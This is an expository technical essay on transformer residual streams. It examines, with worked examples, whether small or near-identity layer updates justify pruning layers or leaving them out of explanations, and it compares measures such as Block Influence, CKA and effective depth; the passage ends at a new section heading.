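# Stability guarantees for transformer representations, and what they show about layers that can be removed or ignored

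## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a vector of up to several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update for each token, which it adds to that token's vector. The running sum for a token is called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction of the next token from the residual stream.

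In many trained models, the later layers change the residual stream rather little, and several theorems give reasons to expect this. People conclude that a layer that barely changes the representation can be removed from the model, which reduces the computation needed to run it, or left out of an explanation of how the model works. That may well be true of a given layer, but whether the theorem or the measurement supports it depends on what "barely changes" means.

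Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, base their argument on measurements. They write the final stream as the input embedding plus the sum of all the layers' updates. Dropping one of many updates would hardly matter if they were independent, but each layer's update depends on the earlier ones. Gromov and colleagues therefore add the condition that the stream leaving the dropped layer must nearly equal the stream entering it, so that the next layer still gets nearly its usual input. They also warn that deleting any layer affects every layer after it. *ShortGPT* (2024) states the conclusion more flatly, saying that certain layers contribute minimally and can be removed without much loss.

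The theorem version of the claim starts from derivatives. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) assume Gaussian, independent weights and inputs, and derive that the variance of the stream grows with depth. They argue that this growth pushes the derivative of a deep layer towards the identity matrix, and they interpret this to mean that the layer behaves like an identity map. They also take the robustness of deep layers to pruning as a sign that these layers "fail to perform meaningful transformations", though the same passage grants that the layers contribute something. *Mix-LN* (2024) had already inferred from a near-identity derivative that a layer has stopped contributing to learning. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) restate both the theorem and the interpretation in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*.

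### One layer in equations

Write $h$ for the stream entering a layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out a pre-norm layer in four steps:

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad \hat h = h + a,$$
$$m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h)), \qquad h' = \hat h + m.$$

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. The layer's update is therefore $u(h) = a + m = h' - h$, where $a$ and $m$ are the attention and MLP outputs, and $h$ and $h'$ are the stream before and after the layer.

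The original transformer used the post-norm order, which normalises the sum:

$$\hat h = \mathrm{Norm}(h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)), \qquad h' = \mathrm{Norm}(\hat h + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat h)).$$

A pre-norm model does not rescale the stream between layers, so the stream can grow until a single final normalisation just before the prediction. A post-norm model rescales the stream twice per layer. If both sublayers of a pre-norm layer output zero, the layer is exactly the identity and deleting it changes nothing, whereas a post-norm layer would still normalise the stream. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why it needs a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) says pre-norm is now the standard.

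The usual normalisation is LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take $\gamma = (1,1)$, $\beta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. The vector $(3,1)$ has mean 2 and $\sigma \approx 1$, so LayerNorm sends it to $(1,-1)$. It sends $(30,10)$ to $(1,-1)$ as well. A gain of $(2,1)$ would turn both results into $(2,-1)$. So a pre-norm sublayer has almost no access to the length of the stream. (Most recent models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean. The point about length carries over.)

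### Norms, derivatives and worst cases

The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|W\|_2$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

sends $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, to $(5, 0)$. No unit vector does better, so the spectral norm is 5, more than any single entry. The same matrix sends $(0.8, -0.6)$ to zero. A large spectral norm is compatible with many directions that the matrix wipes out.

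The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its derivatives at one point, and it predicts how the output responds to a very small change of input there. For $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1^2,\, x_2)$ the Jacobian at $(3,1)$ is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with spectral norm 6. Raising $x_1$ from 3 to 3.01 moves the first output from 9 to 9.0601, about six times the change.

A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a set of inputs. For the same $f$, it is 6 if $x_1$ stays between $-3$ and $3$ and 20 if $x_1$ stays between $-10$ and $10$, but $f$ has no Lipschitz constant over the entire plane. A claim about a Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of inputs.

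The local and worst-case numbers for LayerNorm can be far apart. With the settings above, its Jacobian at $(3,1)$ has a spectral norm of about 0.00001, because small changes to the input leave the output at almost exactly $(1,-1)$. At $(2,2)$ the two coordinates are equal, so $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the norm is 316. This is the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, although the norm is far smaller at most of them. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) proves that, in general, the constant is at most $\|\gamma\|_\infty/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest gain in absolute value.

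The two-dimensional case exaggerates how little LayerNorm's output responds to small changes in its input. After LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a two-coordinate vector, only one direction remains, and dividing by $\sigma$ fixes the length along it. With thousands of coordinates, many other directions remain, and along them the Jacobian at $x$ can be as large as $\|\gamma\|_\infty/\sigma$. Doubling the spread of the stream's coordinates halves this bound, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Most of the theorems about late layers having little effect depend on this factor of $1/\sigma$.

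### Four claims

With these terms the inference comes apart into four claims.

1. The update is small: $\|u(h)\|/\|h\|$ is close to 0 on the inputs of interest.
2. The layer is insensitive to changes in its input: the update stays nearly the same when $h$ changes. In derivatives, the Jacobian $J_u$ of the update is close to 0, so the Jacobian of the whole layer, $I + J_u$, is close to the identity.
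3. Removal leaves the output nearly the same: the model with the layer and the model without it make almost the same predictions on some stated data.
4. The layer has no role: an account of the model's computation loses nothing by leaving it out.

(The wording of claim 2 is a little treacherous. The layer's output does follow its input, one for one. It's the update that ignores it.)

The first two claims are independent. Take the layer $h \mapsto h + b$ for a fixed vector $b$. Its Jacobian is exactly the identity, however long $b$ is. If the stream is $(1,0)$ and $b$ is $(0,100)$, the layer turns the stream by more than 89 degrees, but a test that looks only at derivatives gives the same result as if there were no layer. The MLP in Xiong and colleagues' equations can produce such a shift because it ends in a learned bias. If the weight matrix just before that bias is zero, the sublayer outputs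 only the bias for every token.

Conversely, a short update can have a large derivative. An example is $u(h) = (0,\ 0.01\sin(1000\,h_1))$, whose length never exceeds 0.01 but whose derivative reaches 10. Changing $h_1$ from 0.00157 to 0.00471 changes the update's second coordinate from $+0.01$ to $-0.01$. Two updates of length at most 0.01 can never differ by more than 0.02, so a uniform bound on the update's length also limits its response to a large change of input, but it does not limit the derivative.

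I suspect nobody would mix the two up if pre-norm models did not so often produce both at once.

When the stream has a larger norm, a given update is smaller relative to it, and the factor $1/\sigma$ also makes the update less sensitive to changes in the stream. Both effects have the same cause, so a paper can end up proving one and citing the other.

Trained layers do not look much like $h + b$ on average. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compare the update that layer $j$ writes after an earlier layer $i$ with the update it would write if layer $i$ were absent:

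$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h),$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two layers' updates. For a constant update $\delta_{ij}$ is zero. Kim and Lim divide its length by the length of layer $j$'s actual update. They measured it at saved checkpoints from the training of seven models in three open families (Pythia, OLMo and Amber). For neighbouring layers the average ratio lay between 0.52 and 0.80 at the latest checkpoint they used for each model, against 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest.

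The ratio is relative to the update, so both layers may still write very little compared with the stream. But if the two updates have about the same length, a ratio of 0.5 means that $J_u$ has a spectral norm of roughly 0.5 or more somewhere between the two inputs, and claim 2 fails there even if claim 1 holds. The averages don't settle whether claim 2 fails in late layers, because they cover all depths, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model the strongest coupling is in an early band of layers.

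Claim 3 depends on every layer after the one in question. A later layer may amplify the direction of a small update, while a large update may have no effect on the prediction. For example, if the last layer only doubles the stream, its relative update is 1, but the final normalisation cancels the doubling and the prediction does not change. Claim 3 also depends on the data and on the measure of damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy belongs to the combination of a model, an objective and a calibration dataset (the sample of text used to choose which layers to drop), so changing the objective or the dataset can change which layers count as redundant. Removal experiments partly support this, since Gromov and colleagues' pruned models kept their scores on question answering but did worse on reasoning tasks after any amount of pruning.

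Even successfully removing a layer does not establish claim 4. Suppose two layers each write a fact that the prediction needs, and either copy suffices. Deleting either layer alone preserves the output, but deleting both breaks it. An explanation that leaves out both layers because each could be deleted separately is therefore wrong.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, had little effect on what later layers computed, but affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers seem to do computation that matters for this prediction even though later layers make little use of it. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) similarly notes that when layers' contributions shrink with depth, their computation can be informative even where its output is partly redundant. *Does the VGGT Family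 Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of transformers for 3D vision, notes that similar representations do not by themselves establish that a layer is functionally redundant.

### Three senses of stability

Emadi distinguishes three senses of "stable". Let $X_\ell$ be the streams of all tokens entering layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ the layer as a function, and $X_N$ the final streams.

The first sense is the sensitivity of one layer, meaning the Lipschitz constant of $f_\ell$ on a stated set of inputs. The second is end-to-end sensitivity, $\|\partial X_N/\partial X_\ell\|$, which measures how much a small disturbance at layer $\ell$ can grow by the time it reaches the output. The third is the structure of the gradient, the signal that training sends backwards through the layers. In a pre-norm model each sublayer $k$ has a Jacobian of the form $I + J_k$, and the product over many sublayers expands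 to

$$\prod_k (I + J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + R,$$

where $R$ collects all products of two or more $J_k$. The lone $I$ is a path along which the gradient passes without any multiplication. In a post-norm model the Jacobian of the normalisation multiplies every factor, and the expansion has no such term.

A guarantee of stability in one sense does not carry over to the next. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, 80 layers in a row can amplify a disturbance about 2,000 times. A bound on end-to-end sensitivity limits only the largest amplification, so gradients can still vanish in other directions. For example, a Jacobian that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero has spectral norm 1, but no gradient gets through along the second. The identity term does not guarantee that the signal is preserved, either. In Emadi's counterexample, layers alternately multiply a number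 by $1+a$ and $1-a$. Every layer has its identity path, yet each pair multiplies the signal by $1-a^2$. With $a = 0.5$, 80 layers leave about one hundred-thousandth of it.

These senses bear on the four claims unequally. A Lipschitz constant for a whole pre-norm layer includes the identity, so a layer that satisfies claim 2 has a constant near 1, and a constant near 1 does not establish claim 2. For that one needs a bound on the update alone. End-to-end sensitivity bears on claim 3, at least for small updates. The structure of the gradient concerns training. Emadi trained three models of each design at 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps, and two of the three post-norm runs stalled, with almost no gradient in most of their layers, while all the pre-norm runs kept learning. Emadi does not attribute the difference to the missing identity term, and in any case it would not tell anyone which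 layers of a finished model can go. (Emadi's paper also once contained claims about how stability scales with depth. Reviewers found an error in the derivation and the current version drops them, so a citation should name the version.)

Sun and colleagues' theorem illustrates how easily these senses are confused. It bounds the end-to-end norm by a constant $M$, however deep the network, when the variance of the stream grows exponentially. From this they infer that deep layers are close to the identity. The bound alone doesn't imply that, because if every layer rotated the stream by 90 degrees, the end-to-end norm would be exactly 1 at any depth, yet no layer would be close to the identity. Their better argument is that the term added to $I$ in a single layer's derivative shrinks as the stream grows. Muhtar and colleagues measured the right quantity for that argument, $\|J - I\|_F$, the square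 root of the sum of the squared entries of $J - I$. It fell with depth in the models of 12 to 32 layers that they trained. This is evidence for claim 2, and the measurement doesn't depend on the length of $b$.

The first step in judging such a claim is to state which of the four it is, which layer it concerns and which inputs it covers. One then measures how far the layer moves the residual stream, looks for a derivation or bound that would explain the measurement, and estimates how the later layers affect the difference. The next step is to check whether the trained weights and the actual scale of the stream meet the theorem's assumptions. Deleting the layer then tests the prediction. The layer's role is considered last, because it remains an open question even if deleting the layer does little harm.

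## Measuring how far a layer moves the representation

The relative update compares the length of a layer's update with the length of the stream it is added to:

$$r = \frac{\|u(h)\|}{\|h\|}.$$

If the stream is $(3,4)$, of length 5, and the layer adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $r = 0.2$, and the layer has only lengthened the stream by a fifth. The update $(-0.8, 0.6)$ also has $r = 0.2$, but it turns the stream by about 11 degrees. To tell the two apart one needs the cosine between update and stream,

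$$c = \frac{u \cdot h}{\|u\|\,\|h\|},$$

which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) records both numbers at every layer while models solve reasoning problems that need different numbers of steps. In almost all the Pythia models it covers, $c$ was markedly lower on problems with more steps, so the same layer can give different readings on easy and hard text.

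### From length to angle

Together $r$ and $c$ determine the angle $\theta$ between the stream before the layer and the stream after it:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

Even without $c$, a small $r$ limits the angle. Draw the line through the origin and the new stream $h'$. The distance from $h$ to this line is $\|h\|\sin\theta$. Since $h'$ lies on the line, that distance is at most $\|h - h'\| = r\|h\|$, and so $\sin\theta \le r$. If $r < 1$, then $h \cdot h' = \|h\|^2(1 + rc)$ is positive, which keeps the angle below 90 degrees. Therefore

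$$\theta \le \arcsin(r) \qquad \text{for } r < 1.$$

An update with $r = 0.1$ turns the stream by at most 5.7 degrees, and one with $r = 0.5$ by at most 30 degrees. The turn reaches this bound when $c = -r$, that is, when the update is perpendicular to the new stream. There is no such bound for $r$ above 1. For example, the update $-2h$ reverses the stream.

The converse does not hold, because the update $u = h$ has $r = 1$ but leaves the direction of $h$ unchanged. This update still affects the rest of a pre-norm model. The next layer receives the same normalised input as before, but its update is added to a residual stream twice as long and so turns it only about half as far.

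Two scores in common use depend on $\theta$ alone. Gromov and colleagues use the angular distance, $\theta/\pi$. *ShortGPT* uses Block Influence, one minus the cosine, averaged over texts and tokens:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right].$$

For small angles, Block Influence is roughly $\theta^2/2$ (in radians), so it makes small rotations look smaller than they are. A perpendicular update with $r = 0.1$ has a Block Influence of 0.005 and an angular distance of 0.032. Gromov and colleagues did not expect the choice between the angular distance and the cosine to matter much. It can't change how layers rank on a single token, because both scores increase with the angle, but it can change how they rank when the scores are averaged over tokens. Suppose layer A turns every token by 10 degrees, while layer B turns one token in ten by 60 degrees and doesn't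 turn the rest. Block Influence is 0.015 for A and 0.05 for B, while the mean angular distance is 0.056 for A and 0.033 for B. Layer A therefore does less than B by Block Influence but more by mean angular distance.

*ShortGPT* averages its measure over all tokens, whereas Gromov and colleagues use only the last token of each text. They chose it because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's representation depends on the whole text. Averaging over 10,000 texts, they found the smallest distances among the deeper layers, with a few exceptions. Blocks of layers that included the last one had the largest or nearly the largest distances.

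The angle between the input and output of a block of layers is at most the sum of the angles between the input and output of each layer, and it may be far less. Ten layers that each turn the representation by 5 degrees can turn it by 50 degrees in total or bring it back to its original direction. Gromov and colleagues therefore measure each block as a whole.

### Thirty-two equal updates

Take a model with 32 layers in which the stream starts at zero and every layer adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. By construction, each layer contributes as much as any other. Before the last layer the stream has length $\sqrt{31}$, and after it $\sqrt{32}$. The dot product of the two streams is 31, so

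$$\cos\theta = \frac{31}{\sqrt{31}\,\sqrt{32}} = \sqrt{\frac{31}{32}} \approx 0.984.$$

The last layer turns the stream by about 10 degrees and has a Block Influence of 0.016. The second layer turns it by 45 degrees and has a Block Influence of 0.29, nearly twenty times as much. The scores differ only because one layer comes later than the other. Subtracting either update from the final sum leaves a vector whose cosine with the original sum is 0.984.

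A falling score alone is therefore not evidence that late layers do less. Only a departure from the value that addition alone would produce needs explaining. If the updates have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, layer $\ell$ has $r = 1/\sqrt{\ell - 1}$, which declines smoothly. Csordás and colleagues found a different pattern when they measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The relative update stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Accumulation alone does not produce a sharp drop at layer 40, so something in the trained weights must cause it.

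The cosine $c$ changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, positive in the next few, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive after the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as writing new ones. They caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, and that when an update both strengthens an old feature and writes a new one, $c$ shows only the strengthening. The second caveat is serious because even when $c = 0.1$, the part of the update perpendicular to the stream has 99.5% of the update's length.

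### Directions that matter more than others

All the measures so far treat every direction alike, although later layers may respond strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all to a change in another. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer can be essential even when its cosine score (one minus the cosine, as in Block Influence) is arbitrarily small. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, the paper constructs a transformer that answers every item correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly $\epsilon$. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong, because later layers amplify the small change it makes. The other layers score higher because they make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the prediction.

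A theorem of this kind shows what is possible and leaves open how often it happens. Hinostroza and colleagues checked the 28 middle layers of three models on ten datasets, and correlated the cosine score with the change in accuracy after removing each layer. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would mean that the score predicts the loss perfectly. In OLMo, layer 16 has a low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. (They also report that the score put a layer at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 ranks, a random order would miss 96.4% of the time, so exact agreement is a harsh test, though the score barely beats chance at it.)

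Leaving out the first and last two layers as obvious outliers lowered the correlations, because those are the layers on which a cosine score is most clearly right. *No Free Swap* (2026) shows the same split in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. It tests Block Influence against an interchange score, which compares layers with their neighbours. The two scores agreed closely on the layers near the ends (correlation 0.96), but hardly at all on the order of the removable middle layers, which are the ones people want to remove (rank correlation 0.14, not distinguishable from zero).

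One remedy is to weight directions differently when computing the cosine. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) replaces the ordinary dot product $x^\top y$ with $x^\top M y$, where the matrix $M$ gives some directions more weight than others. For example, if a layer adds the update $(0, 0.1)$ to the stream $(1, 0)$, the ordinary cosine between the old and new stream is 0.995. If the output responds ten times as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first, the right weights are $M = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, and the cosine falls to 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Finding the right $M$ is difficult because it requires knowing how a change in the stream affects the output through the rest of the model.

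### Comparing whole sets of representations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers over many inputs at once. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the stream at one layer, and $H'$ the same for another layer, in both cases after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^\top H\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|H'^\top H'\|_F},$$

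with the same root-sum-of-squares norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ as before. The value lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains it as the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, each holding the dot product of every pair of inputs at one layer. CKA is thus high when inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, both sets need the same inputs but may have different numbers of coordinates, so CKA can compare different models.

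CKA doesn't measure how far a layer moves the stream, because it ignores rotations and constant shifts. If a layer rotated every stream by 90 degrees, Block Influence would be 1, its value for perpendicular vectors, while CKA would also be 1, its value for identical representations. The layer $h \mapsto h + b$ also gets a CKA of exactly 1, however long $b$ is, because subtracting the means removes $b$.

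CKA also depends heavily on the directions with the largest spread. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of 1,000 others. A layer leaves that direction unchanged and replaces the values in all the others with unrelated values of the same size. CKA is then $10^8/(10^8 + 1000)$, or about 0.99999. CKA can also understate similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling some features, duplicating them or adding redundant ones can lower CKA between two representations that match exactly by the paper's criteria.

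Rotations may be rare in practice. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared CKA with the cosine between a single input's representations at two layers, averaged over inputs. In DeiT-S, a 12-layer image classifier, the two followed the same course with depth, and a systematic rotation would have separated them. Jiang and colleagues credit the skip connections, by which each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. In a nine-layer network without skip connections, CKA did not track how well each layer's representation could be classified, and in one with them it did. (Their cosine subtracts the mean over all inputs first, so it doesn't register a constant shift either.)

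### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense the CKA values of all pairs of layers into one number. They first average CKA over all pairs of layers that are $k$ apart:

$$\hat\varrho(k) = \frac{1}{L-k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-k} \mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell, H_{\ell+k}).$$

The effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is then

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L}{S}, \qquad S = 1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,\hat\varrho(k).$$

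Statisticians use the same formula to estimate how many independent measurements a series of correlated ones is equivalent to. $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be $L$ if the representations at different layers had nothing in common, and 1 if they were all the same up to rotation, scale and shift.

In models of 7 billion parameters and more, the measured values lie between 1.15 and 2.30, although these models have 32 to 64 layers. It is tempting to conclude that they use about two layers and waste the rest. Gahtan and colleagues show why that is wrong by calculating the value for updates that are as diverse as possible. Assume that all updates have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and are uncorrelated with one another, and that the stream at layer $i$ is the sum of the first $i$ of them. Its covariance is then $i\Sigma$. For $i < j$, layers $i$ and $j$ share the first $i$ updates, so their cross-covariance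 is $i\Sigma$ as well, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{i^2\|\Sigma\|_F^2}{i\|\Sigma\|_F \cdot j\|\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{i}{j}.$$

In the formula for $S$, the weight $L-k$ cancels the factor $1/(L-k)$ in $\hat\varrho(k)$, so $S$ is one plus $2/L$ times the sum of CKA over all pairs. For a fixed $j$ the terms $i/j$ add up to $(j-1)/2$. Summing over $j$ gives $L(L-1)/4$, and $S$ becomes

$$1 + \frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{L(L-1)}{4} = \frac{L+1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1} < 2.$$

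A 32-layer model whose layers all write something new has an effective depth of 1.94, and one with 1,000 such layers has an effective depth of 1.998. Effective depth is small because the residual stream at each layer contains all the earlier updates.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging the stream over the tokens of each passage. They report the gap between $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ and the reference as a percentage of the reference. Seven of the sixteen show the range:

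| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Gap below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the reference, by 20 to 44%, and models of the same family tend to have similar gaps. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also falls below it when each token's vector is scaled to the same length before averaging, which suggests that a few tokens with massive activations cause the difference.

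To find the source of the gap, Gahtan and colleagues built references that match each model more closely. One uses the measured sizes of the updates but still assumes that they are uncorrelated. Another also includes the input embedding, which remains part of every later stream. All sixteen models fall below both, by 17 to 77%, so neither uneven update sizes nor the embedding explains the gap. A third reference adds the measured similarity between updates, and every model lies above it, by 3 to 89%. Correlated updates are therefore enough to produce the gap, but the third reference overestimates its size. Mistral-7B, for example, is 21% below the simple reference and 44% above the third.

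The measured relative updates are consistent with this view of the stream as a running sum. Gahtan and colleagues divide the size of each update by the size of the stream after the layer, then average over layers. This average falls from 0.54 in a 12-layer model to 0.18 in a 64-layer model. If the updates were all the same size and perpendicular to one another, it would fall from 0.47 to 0.23, so adding up more updates would account for most of the measured decline.

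Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low effective depth as unused depth, and several of their results support this. Models with random weights have a similarly low ratio of effective to actual depth. Training also has no consistent effect. Multiplying their ratios by the number of layers gives an effective depth that rises with training from about 1.11 to 1.47 in Llama-3.1-8B but falls from about 1.51 to 1.08 in Qwen3.5-2B. In the three OLMo-2 models, the gap was near 40% at the earliest trained checkpoints and stayed there, while in Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% to 26% over training.

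They also trained small 12-layer models in which each sublayer multiplies the incoming stream by a factor $\gamma$ before adding its output. Effective depth barely changed at $\gamma = 0.75$. It rose clearly at 0.5 and 0.25, but those models learned almost nothing beyond how often each character occurs.

Effective depth also does not identify which layers to remove. Block Influence, a local score, did this far better despite its blind spots when Gahtan and colleagues skipped two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 4.6 to 5.8 when they chose the layers by Block Influence, and to 662 when they chose them by their effect on $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$.

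### Representations on a straight line

Jiang and colleagues offer a theorem for the observation that nearby layers have similar representations. For layers $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \ell_3$, it states that

$$\cos(h^{(\ell_1)}, h^{(\ell_3)}) < \cos(h^{(\ell_2)}, h^{(\ell_3)}).$$

The premise is that training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has led the network to move its representations along a geodesic, a shortest path between the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. Jiang and colleagues take this from earlier work on residual networks and say that it may hold only approximately. In the proof it becomes a much more concrete assumption, that each input's representation moves in equal steps along a straight line:

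$$h^{(\ell)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{\ell}{L}\right)h^{(0)} + \tfrac{\ell}{L}\,h^{(L)}.$$

From there the result is plane geometry. A point that travels along a straight segment towards $h^{(\ell_3)}$ makes an ever smaller angle with it, unless the line passes through the origin. (The published proof also assumes that the two endpoints have length 1, and it contains a slip in differentiating the length of $h^{(\ell)}$. The conclusion needs neither the assumption nor the faulty step.)

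The premise does little to support removing late layers, because on such a line every layer adds the same vector, $(h^{(L)} - h^{(0)})/L$, and the last layer contributes as much as the first. Rising similarity does not confirm the premise either. In the model with equal perpendicular updates, the cosine between layers $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{i/j}$, which also rises as $i$ approaches $j$, even though the path turns 90 degrees at every layer.

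To connect similarity to prediction, Jiang and colleagues apply the final classifier to the representation at each layer and look for saturation events, in which the top prediction stops changing after some layer. Their second theorem states that if the cosine with the last layer rises from one layer to the next, so does the probability of the correct class, which means that once the model has the right answer, further layers only make it more confident.

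This theorem needs two further assumptions. The first is neural collapse, a state that some classifiers approach late in training. In this state, all inputs of a class have nearly the same final representation, and the classifier's weight vectors point in directions that are equally far apart. This requires at least $K - 1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. DeiT-S has 384 dimensions, enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the thousand classes of ImageNet, the two datasets used to test it. GPT-2 also has too few, with 768 dimensions for 50,257 possible tokens. The second assumption is that the representation has the same length at successive layers. This contradicts the straight line of the first theorem, because no three distinct points on a line are equally far from the origin.

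The theorem gives a reason to expect saturation in an idealised classifier with few classes. In real models, saturation is an empirical observation, which Jiang and colleagues also made in Llama 3. It concerns stopping at an early layer, which is a different intervention from deleting a layer from the middle. Even stopping early may reduce accuracy. In a 12-layer DeiT trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images kept rising until the last layer. Jiang and colleagues use their own definition of effective depth, the first layer at which accuracy reaches a chosen level, and for this model it was 12. Because definitions differ, a citation of "effective depth" should say which one it uses.

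### Which numbers to report

For a claim about one layer, the relative update $r$, the cosine $c$ and the angle belong together. The first gives the size of the update, the second shows whether it lies along the stream, and the angle allows comparison with published scores. CKA is useful for comparing models or distant layers, preferably next to a per-input cosine that would reveal a rotation. Each measure has a value that equal, mutually perpendicular updates would produce at layer $\ell$ (from the second layer on), starting from a stream of zero:

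| Measure | What leaves it unchanged | Value for equal perpendicular updates |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update | the direction of the update | $1/\sqrt{\ell-1}$ |
| Block Influence | rescaling either stream | $1 - \sqrt{(\ell-1)/\ell}$ |
| Angular distance | rescaling either stream | $\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{(\ell-1)/\ell}$ |
| CKA with the previous layer | rotation, uniform rescaling, constant shift | $(\ell-1)/\ell$ |
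| Effective depth | rotation, uniform rescaling, constant shift | $2L/(L+1)$ for the whole model |

The measurement can proceed as follows.

1. Choose text of the kind the claim covers, including hard examples if it covers them, and record the unnormalised stream before and after the layer for every token.
2. Compute $r$, $c$ and the angle per token. Report the median and a high percentile, such as the 99th, along with the mean, because a layer that acts strongly on one token in a hundred has a small average. Report the first token separately, since massive activations can dominate it.
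3. If the claim concerns a block of layers, compare the block's input directly with its output.
4. Compare the results with the table, and with a reference that uses the model's own numbers. If the updates were perpendicular to one another and to the embedding, the squared length of the stream would equal the squared length of the embedding plus those of all earlier updates. A longer stream means that the updates tend to point the same way.
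5. Repeat the measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Where the trained layer gives the same values as the random one, the small update is no sign that training left that layer idle.

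## Deriving how little a late layer can move the representation

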